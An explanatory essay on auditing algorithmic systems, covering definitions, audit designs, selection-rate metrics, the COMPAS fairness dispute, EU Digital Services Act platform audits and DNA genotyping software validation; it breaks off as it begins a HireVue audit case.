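# Algorithm audits: why they are hard to do well and what a clear scope can fix

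## What an algorithm audit is

In an algorithm audit, an examiner assesses an automated system against stated expectations, so that someone has to answer for the result. The system might be software that screens job applications, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, or the ranking of posts in a social media feed. Regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and academics all conduct audits, with very different powers and for different readers. Algorithm auditing is newer than auditing in finance or food safety. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed it as a research method for online platforms. In 2023, New York City introduced the first law to require such audits, which applied to hiring tools, according to the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa in *Opening AI's Black Box* (Penn Engineering, 2026), an interview about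 a book Metaxa co-wrote.

The book *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) defines an audit broadly, as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or unstated aim.

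Birhane and colleagues consider auditors independent if they are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, even if they work for the same company. An audit must also have an identified target, which excludes studies of toy models trained only to illustrate a point. However, a widely used open-source model may stand in for a commercial product that outsiders cannot access. A paper that examines fairness in the abstract, without comparing any real deployment with what people expect of it, is not an audit either.

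The two definitions differ on whether it is an audit when a vendor's own engineers carefully check their product against its advertised accuracy. The book's definition includes this kind of check. Birhane and colleagues would not count it, and Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word when a product team does the checking. The stricter definition is more useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a result, because engineers who audit their own system must find fault with their own choices. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also lists independence as a feature of an audit, and says the usual purpose is to check compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines.

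In the interview, Metaxa describes AI audits as probing a system from the outside, without access to its internals. Much academic and journalistic work fits that description, but neither definition requires an audit to be done from the outside, and auditors' access varies a good deal.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has a target, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion, and a party that acts on the conclusion. All five appear in a dispute that predates the term "algorithm audit" by decades. American Airlines launched the reservation system SABRE in 1960, and travel agents came to use it to book flights on many airlines. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and competitors noticed that this flight was often American's, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

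The target here was SABRE's display of search results, and the criterion was that a system selling every airline's flights should not favour its owner's. For evidence, the rival airlines compiled data on patterns in the results, according to Penn Engineering's interview, and concluded that the display was biased. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, was the party that acted, opening an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, acknowledged the preferential display and testified that it was the "competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In 1984, Sandvig and colleagues report, the Board required reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight each carried. The rival airlines had no hand in engineering SABRE, so they meet Birhane and colleagues' test of independence. They also had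 money at stake, which shows that an auditor can meet that test without being neutral.

The target of an audit is what the auditor examines, which can be a model, a product that contains the model, one organisation's use of that product, or the organisation's procedures. The criterion is the standard, claim or expectation against which the auditor judges the target. Birhane and colleagues observe that criteria range from loose ethical principles to an exact numerical threshold. *AI System Evaluations*, a text from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, says that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations. Evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to compare the target with the criterion, from output statistics to staff interviews. The conclusion states whether the target meets the criterion, and ideally how sure the auditor is. The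 audit's scope sets the bounds on all of these, and a careful auditor writes it down before testing begins.

Few auditors can change the systems they audit. Diakopoulos stresses that audits produce information that others must understand and use, and Birhane and colleagues found that only some of the audit studies they reviewed led to the accountability their authors wanted.

### Tests, assessments, assurance and certificates

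*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, finds that people often use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (adversarial attempts to provoke a system into failing) as if they meant the same thing. These exercises differ in the question they are meant to answer and in what a reader may do with the answer. Technique does not separate them, since an exercise called an evaluation can use nearly the same analysis as an audit.

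Suppose a vendor sells software that scores CVs, and an employer uses the scores to decide which applicants a recruiter will phone.

| Exercise | What someone does with the CV screener | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The vendor's engineers score 1,000 old CVs and count how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters. | A measurement |
| Impact assessment | Before buying, the employer asks which applicants could lose out, such as people returning from parental leave, and plans how to protect them. | A forecast and a plan |
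| Audit | An examiner who did not build the software compares the shares of men and women it advances at this employer with a stated threshold. | A finding that an employer, regulator or applicant can use |
| Assurance | An assessor checks the vendor's claim that the software ignores applicants' names and tells buyers how confident they can be in it. | A degree of confidence in a stated claim |
| Certification | A certifying body compares the software or the vendor's procedures with a published standard. | A certificate, or a refusal |

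These exercises can build on one another. An audit may use the engineers' test as evidence, a statement of assurance may rely on the audit, and a certifying body may rely on both. Some detail is lost along the way, so an employer who sees only the certificate may not know which CVs the engineers used or which version of the software the certifying body looked at.

An impact assessment differs from the rest because it usually starts before anyone has settled what to measure. Bogen sorts assessments along a spectrum, from open exploration of possible harms to analysis of one harm with a defined metric. She argues that specific findings are better at forcing action, but that this is no reason to give up the broader search. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records a suggestion that government should require internal impact assessments for high-risk systems in place of independent audits.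 An internal assessment would be a poor substitute for an audit of the CV screener, because an employer could foresee the problem of parental leave, write it down, and never find out whether the software rejects the people concerned.

Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor gives that a stated claim is true. Accountants give either reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, which means only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. The claim matters as much as the grade of assurance, because an auditor can be highly confident that a hiring screener ignores names and still not know whether it picks good employees. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, see a related gap in existing tools, few of which address both the process of designing and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces.

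An audit can end with a list of faults, or with a finding that there was too little evidence to decide. Certification turns the conclusion into a pass. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of audits in which passing is the goal and critics of the system are then supposed to drop their objections. The definition of an audit does not support that expectation.

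### Who conducts the audit

In a first-party audit, an organisation has staff who did not build its system examine it. In a second-party audit, it brings in a contractor or partner to do this. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no such tie to the organisation examines the system. For the CV screener, the auditors might be the vendor's compliance department, a consultancy the vendor hires, or a university team that submits invented CVs without asking the vendor.

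Labels in the literature do not fully match these terms. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the audited organisation an "internal auditor", which includes a hired consultancy. Their example is the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. The same firm can therefore be independent under the Act, internal in Birhane and colleagues' terms and second-party in the terms used here, so it is safer to ask who hired the auditor than to rely on the label.

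How much a reader can rely on an audit's result depends partly on who the auditor is. Bogen ties this to whether the developer or deployer controls which systems are open to inquiry, what the auditor may ask, and what becomes public. The vendor's compliance department may see every score the software has produced, but a buyer has to trust the vendor's account of what it found. The university team can publish what it likes but can observe little. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* says that organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, but that pressure to publish can make self-examination less rigorous.

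### From housing tests to platforms

Algorithm audits take much of their method from a test for racial discrimination rather than from accountancy. In the test, two people, one Black and one white, separately approach the same housing agent about the same advertised home. The organisers have assigned them similar incomes and household circumstances and trained them on the same script. The two have no contact during the test, and each records alone what the agent said, offered and showed. One unequal pair of visits might be chance, but a consistent difference across many pairs is hard to explain except as discrimination.

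Such studies predate the 1970s work by economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that Sandvig and colleagues credit as the first. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace the method to a civil rights committee in Manhattan, whose testers visited 27 firms in November 1953 and March 1954 and found discrimination against Black renters in 22 cases. During the 1960s, campaigners began using tests for enforcement. In Chicago in 1966, tests supplied the evidence for 74 complaints against 16 real estate brokers. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 then gave private groups standing to sue, and testing spread quickly. HUD ran the first nationwide study in 1977. About 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped for housing in matched pairs across 40 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American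 Housing Markets* (1979). In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the use of such tests in enforcement.

The method developed differently in research and enforcement. A research study estimates how common discrimination is across a market, while an enforcement test focuses on one agent from the start. HUD explains that, to protect a research study's claim to objectivity, its results are not directly available for action against a particular agent.

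Sandvig and colleagues proposed algorithm audits as research, but their version was closer to enforcement. A few companies dominate the markets that interested them (Google's share of search was as high as 98% in some countries), so an algorithm audit would normally examine one named platform instead of sampling many, as housing audits do with landlords. They thought this made it resemble investigative reporting or a prosecution, and they expected organised opposition from the companies.

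Algorithm auditors also inherited a cheaper version of the paired test, in which researchers send employers invented CVs that match in education and experience but carry different names, such as Emily and Lakisha. Because the researchers assign the names at random, they can rule out differences between testers, which nobody can do with live actors. An auditor can feed the same CVs to an automated screener.

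### The main designs

Today's audit designs mostly follow the list in Sandvig and colleagues' paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) later adapted that list for regulators.

- In a code review, auditors read the software or a plain-English description of it, and learn what its engineers told it to optimise.
- In a scraping audit, a script queries a platform again and again and stores what comes back, until a change to the site's layout breaks the script.
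- With simulated accounts, or "sock puppets", programs pose as users with chosen traits, and the auditors compare what each one receives.
- With donated data, real users share what a platform showed them, by answering a survey or installing a browser extension.
- In an internal review, auditors work with the organisation's cooperation, reading design documents, logs and earlier test results and interviewing staff.

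No audit design is best for every question. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code review would reveal much, although it sounds the most thorough, because no engineer writes code telling the program to discriminate, and harm can come from how an algorithm and its data combine. Simulated accounts let the auditor control each trait, but they are at best a proxy for real people. Donated data records the experience of real users, though the volunteers may not resemble other users.

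An audit's result can depend on its design. Suppose a CV screener doesn't use names but marks applicants down for gaps in employment. It will pass a paired test because it gives identical scores to two CVs that differ only in the name. But if more women than men in the actual applicant pool have taken time out to raise children, it will still advance a smaller share of the women than of the men. To detect this, an auditor has to look at what happened to real applicants.

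### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances:

selection rate = number of applicants advanced ÷ number of applicants in the group

The impact ratio then compares each group with the group that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

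Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the screener advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio here is exactly at that threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if the screener had advanced one fewer woman.

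So a single applicant can tip the result, and chance alone can produce a gap this large. Even if the screener had no tendency to favour either sex, a difference of ten percentage points or more would appear about 15% of the time with 100 applicants in each group but almost never with 1,000, although the ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It flags adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. It does not define illegal discrimination, since an employer who turns down one woman because she is a woman breaks the law whatever the selection rates are. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the three-step test courts have used where nobody intended harm. First, the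 plaintiff shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer may then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The impact ratio addresses only part of the first step. A screener with a ratio of 0.7 may be lawful if it checks for a licence that the job requires, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may be unlawful if the disparity is significant and the scores are unrelated to the work. Comparing selection rates cannot answer the legal question, which Burrows (2026) describes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job discrimination law.

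The law behind the rule is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that liability should reach only practices with a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Burrows sees the administration's position as an attack on a foundational civil rights protection. The EEOC has meanwhile moved to rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, though other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. An auditor who uses 0.8 as a criterion now needs a better reason than its presence in federal guidance.

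## Unclear objectives: what the system is tested against

The four-fifths rule may be losing its official backing, but it is precise. Two auditors who apply it to the same hiring data will compute the same ratio and agree on whether it falls below 0.8. Many audits have no criterion this definite. The parties may disagree about which property the system should have, or the law may impose a duty without specifying how to test for compliance. Even a published standard may require so little that a poor audit can meet it.

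### COMPAS: one set of scores, two verdicts

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An interviewer asks the defendant up to 137 questions, on subjects including childhood, housing and boredom, and the software combines the answers with the defendant's criminal record, as Geiger and colleagues describe. The resulting score runs from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

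In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a reoffender if they had a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some minor local offences. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

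The journalists had at least two years of records for 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled medium or high risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
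| Of those labelled medium or high risk, share with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the tool's two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to receive a low score. The journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

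Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. The company pointed to the last row of the table, where people with a medium or high score go on to have a new arrest at roughly the same rate in both groups, about six in ten. Statisticians call this property predictive parity, and Northpointe held that a fair risk score should have it.

ProPublica's data also contained an error, but it doesn't settle the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the error to how the journalists assembled their two-year dataset, which raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and a larger effect on the positive predictive value, which was Northpointe's measure.

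Each side had chosen a measure that matters to someone. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being rated dangerous anyway. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise the judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

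In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculates how unequal false positive rates could affect defendants' penalties under a simple policy that gives longer penalties to people labeled high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the extra length multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the label added 100 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve about 21 days more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

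### Why both sides could be right

It would be natural to ask Northpointe for a tool that satisfies both measures. Chouldechova shows that this is usually impossible, using an equation that links four quantities for any one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
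- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. All of these come from the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

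FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Those 300 make up 60% of the high-risk labels, so the tool also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 180 of them high risk and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

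The tool is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk label is equally reliable. The false positive rates differ only because the base rates do. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% to match the first would mean wrongly labeling 280 people in that group as high-risk, and only 39% of its high-risk labels would be correct. A judge would then have to remember that the same label meant a 60% chance of reoffending for a defendant in the first group and a 39% chance for one in the second.

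The Broward County figures present a similar choice. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive value equal for both groups, would make the tool miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, it missed 28%.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same actual rate of reoffending in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof covers any way of assigning risk, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the problem.

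These results rule out exact equality on every measure, but they leave room for compromise. Chouldechova finds that letting predictive values differ even slightly between groups makes a wide range of error rates possible, and she thinks this may sometimes be the best course. An auditor could test COMPAS against a limit on each kind of difference. But somebody has to set those limits by weighing wrongly labelled defendants against missed reoffenders, and the equation can't be used to decide how much weight each should get.

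### What an arrest stands for

Some critics think the mathematical debate misses the real disagreement. Geiger and colleagues discuss Ben Green's argument that the two sides view the criminal justice system differently. Some people think crime records show who commits crimes, while others think they largely show whom the police choose to arrest.

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests. ProPublica took its two-year period from Northpointe's guide, which says the score should predict a new "offense". ProPublica counted arrests instead because nobody has a record of every offence. The base rate p in the equation is therefore a rate of rearrest.

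Suppose 60% of people in each group reoffend, but the police catch five in six reoffenders in the first group and only half in the second. The records would then show new arrests for 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, the same base rates as in the example above. The groups would look different even though their members reoffended at the same rate, and because the true base rates are equal, the measures would no longer have to conflict.

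Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate of white people. They conclude that making the tool fairer need not make it worse at its real task, predicting reoffending, even if it becomes worse at predicting arrests.

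Their evidence is strongest for drug offences, where officers have a lot of freedom over whom to stop and search, but the pattern is different for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested a larger share of the white offenders, mostly because arrests were rarer in places where more of the offenders were Black. For these crimes, arrest records would understate the gap between the groups, or even reverse it.

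Fogliato and colleagues found that the size and direction of the racial gap varied by crime, and they could study only incidents known to the police. They do not conclude that arrests are a safe measure of violence. Neither side seems able to rely on a general assumption about what arrests mean. Green's objection is probably strongest against the general COMPAS score, which covers any new misdemeanour or felony, and weaker against the separate score for violence.

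To judge whether COMPAS is fair, an auditor needs someone else to decide which errors matter most and whether an arrest is good enough evidence of a crime. ProPublica and Northpointe each made these decisions for themselves, and each reported a result that was correct given its choices. A measure can also fail to capture a goal that everyone agrees on.

### The Digital Services Act: from duties to tests

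Legislation could settle such questions in advance, as New York City did for hiring tools by fixing a single metric. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead sets a broad duty. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, and have independent auditors check every year that they are meeting this and their other duties.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, list the main kinds of risk a platform must consider: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights and democratic processes, and harms in areas such as public health and gender-based violence. The platform has to look at its recommendation systems, moderation and interface design, among other things. However, Terzis and colleagues note that the law does not specify a method for assessing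 any of this.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform has done enough to stop its video feed from harming teenagers' health. The law leaves the auditor to decide which videos are harmful, whose feeds to examine, how long to watch them, and what share of harmful videos would be too high. These choices can change the answer. For example, a teenager who searches for diets may see a very different feed from one who searches for football, so an auditor who examines only the football fan's feed could find nothing wrong.

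The European Commission's rules for these audits require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for what is sufficient. The Commission judges this case by case.

### What the first auditors checked

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors coped with this freedom. They read four reports from the first round of DSA audits, about 180 pages covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another, KPMG, had audited TikTok. For each platform, the researchers recorded the methods the auditors said they had used, the evidence they cited, the limits they admitted and the conclusions they reached.

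The researchers chose three provisions that are much narrower than the duties on systemic risk. Platforms must let users change how the recommendation system works for them. They may not show advertising based on profiling to people whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Nor may they target advertising by profiling people on sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. Even here, the auditors applied quite different tests:

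| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes over the whole period |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Said the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertising to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
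| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for the data they use | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

The first row shows how much the choice of test matters. A setting that is easy to find but has no noticeable effect on what a user sees would pass the check on Facebook and should fail the one on YouTube. EY reached a positive conclusion on both, so a reader who saw only the conclusions might think that users of the two platforms have the same degree of control. Because EY did both audits, the firm's general approach to auditing cannot explain the difference between the two checks.

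The third row has a similar weakness. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" may be able to reach many of them by targeting an interest in low-sugar recipes. Checking the menu of options or a list of banned words will not reveal this.

Solarova and colleagues are also troubled that KPMG reached less favourable conclusions about TikTok where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY reached positive ones despite comparable difficulties. This pattern could discourage auditors from being candid. But KPMG's answer is arguably the most useful of the three, because readers can learn from it what nobody has yet established. An auditor who lacks evidence is supposed to say so, and a refusal to give an opinion is not a finding that the platform broke the law.

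The firms did follow a published standard, ISAE 3000, which accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. It describes ways of gathering evidence, such as inspecting documents, watching a procedure, questioning staff and repeating a check independently. These methods suit a payroll system, which will probably work tomorrow as it did today. They suit recommendation systems less well, because developers constantly change them by retraining them and running experiments. ISAE 3000 also does not define "reasonable certainty" about a user's age, so each firm had to interpret the phrase for itself.

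In fairness to the auditors, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also examined only four reports, from a first round of a practice that is still developing. They accept that very rigid rules could suit some platforms badly, and that conventional audits can cover matters such as security and staffing that nobody can observe from outside.

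The researchers propose adding tests with simulated users. In their example, an auditor creates two sets of accounts that differ only in the user's age, 14 to 17 in one and 18 to 25 in the other. Each account watches videos on a topic such as gaming for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor counts the related advertisements. If the platform does not show the minors significantly fewer of these than the adults, the researchers would conclude that it is profiling minors.

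This test is closer to what users experience than a check of documents, but it still doesn't match the law. The DSA bans profiled advertising to known minors altogether, so a platform that showed them half as much of it as it showed adults would pass the test while breaking the law. A platform could also obey the law and fail, either because it places gaming advertisements beside gaming videos for everyone, which requires no profile of the viewer, or because the auditor has too few accounts to detect a real difference. Solarova and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, but it shows how hard it is to turn even a fairly specific legal duty into a sound test.

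### DNA software: a standard that requires too little

Since 2020, US forensic laboratories have had a detailed technical standard for testing probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates whether a person contributed to a DNA sample. Analysts use the software when evidence is hard to interpret, for example because several people have touched the same object. The best-known products are TrueAllele and STRmix, which 91 US laboratories were using by March 2025, according to its makers.

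The software produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the person contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. The ratio depends partly on the analyst, who has to tell the software how many people's DNA seems to be in the mixture.

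Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it has to carry out an internal validation, in which it tests the software on samples whose contributors it knows. ASB 018, a standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board, sets requirements for these tests. Among other things, the laboratory must address the software's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. It must also evaluate the inputs that users choose, and consider what happens when an analyst overestimates or underestimates the number of contributors. It must use samples that represent the range it intends to analyse, perform "sufficient" studies and keep a record of them.

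The purpose is to find out where the software stops being reliable. A laboratory might learn that it can trust the results for mixtures from up to three people but not from five. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) mentions two federal cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, in which courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

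Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five validation reports on different versions of STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They first listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, taking the most permissive reading of any ambiguous requirement. On that basis, all five validations could count as compliant. But when the researchers compared the reports with the standard's aims, which they drew from its text and an accompanying factsheet, they found that the laboratories repeatedly fell short.

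Some laboratories tested the software without testing the analyst's part in the result. According to their reports, the Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories gave STRmix the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know. In one New York validation, analysts had to estimate the number. They guessed too low for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and as a result the software wrongly favored excluding some true contributors. A laboratory that supplies the correct number will never see this kind of error. It can still comply with ASB 018, because the standard lists performance and user inputs separately. The laboratory can measure accuracy with perfect inputs, then show in another experiment that changing the inputs changes the likelihood ratio.

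The laboratories also tended not to state in advance what result they would count as a failure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and wrongly pointed away from up to 16% of true contributors, and the laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". The report does not explain why 16% was acceptable, or what rate would have been too high. A defence lawyer might well have set a stricter limit on false positives than a laboratory would. Other reports use words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive", which are too vague to test.

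The amount of testing varied widely too. To check whether repeated runs on the same sample give similar answers, Maryland used a single four-person mixture, while New York's later validation used eight samples with two to five contributors. Both could claim their studies were "sufficient" because ASB 018 doesn't set a minimum or require a laboratory to justify its own.

Most importantly, none of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any type of sample. One of the New York reports says that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Another says that a trained analyst would recognise and correct certain faulty results, although the laboratory had not tested this. The factsheet says that validation should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works, but the standard itself refers only to "limitations", which it does not define or require laboratories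 to list.

Jin and colleagues did not test STRmix, so their findings don't show that it gives unreliable results in court. Their evidence about laboratories is also limited. They estimate that around 100 such validation reports exist, but they found only five in a repository to which laboratories contribute voluntarily. Three of these predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. An accreditation body might also interpret the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional stake in how courts view it.

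Still, their main argument depends on the wording of the standard, which anyone can check. Verbs such as "address" and "consider" require a laboratory to pay attention to something, but not to achieve any particular result. Three laboratories could comply with the standard before it existed, which also suggests that it did little to change their work.

Vague wording has a legitimate purpose. Laboratories use different equipment and receive different kinds of samples, so a single limit could be too strict for one and too lax for another. But a standard can let each laboratory choose its own limit and still require it to write that limit down before testing begins. Jin and colleagues recommend this kind of precision, and laboratories would keep most of their flexibility.

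### Advice and assurance

Weak standards matter because other people rely on them. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that the genotyping software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the Standards Board, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. A judge who relies on compliance in this way is unlikely to check how many five-person mixtures a laboratory tested.

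In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the four UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, published a discussion paper on auditing algorithms. The forum found few specific rules or standards for auditors to follow outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. It concluded that "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice".

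Advice can help a company improve its system, and the company can ask the auditor what a phrase such as "reasonable accuracy" means. Assurance is for people who were not involved in the audit and cannot ask, such as a judge, a regulator or a parent whose child uses the platform. They need to know that the auditor applied a test others would recognise, and that the system could have failed it.

By this reasoning, much of what the DSA auditors issued as assurance was closer to advice, because they had no agreed tests for the duties they were checking. The genotyping reports suggest that the regulators' condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an agreed standard helps only if it requires someone to decide what counts as failure. The Colorado report found several results that wrongly pointed away from true contributors, and told analysts to "exhibit caution" in such situations. That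 may be good advice for an analyst, but it gives a court no rule for deciding which results to exclude.

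## Which system is audited, and at what level

Even when auditors agree on a criterion, they can reach opposite verdicts by examining different things. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. A coin that favours one side when flipped properly is hard to make, but a practised person can control how an ordinary coin lands. An auditor who tests only the coin will find nothing wrong, while one who watches the flip may discover cheating.

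With hiring software, "the system" can mean at least four things:

| Target | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The calculation that turns one applicant's data into a score | The vendor may build a different model for the next employer |
| A product | The tests applicants take and the vendor's way of building models | An employer may set a stricter cut-off than the vendor tested |
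| One employer's use | The scores and cut-offs for that employer's own applicants | Recruiters may treat applicants with the same score differently |
| The whole decision process | Everything from the job advertisement to the offer, including the people involved | Other employers may reject the same people for the same reasons |

Three companies described in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) used the term "AI audit" for different kinds of checks. Pymetrics had computer scientists test its engineering processes, HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language.

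### HireVue: one assessment among many

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded video answers and games. Its most disputed feature was facial analysis, which meant a candidate's facial movements could affect the score. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company falsely denied using facial recognition (EPIC, *In re HireVue*).

In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited HireVue at the company's request. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the target as one use of HireVue's "pre-built" assessments, hiring people early in their careers. These assessments score and rank candidates on eight general qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer looks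 at the rest.

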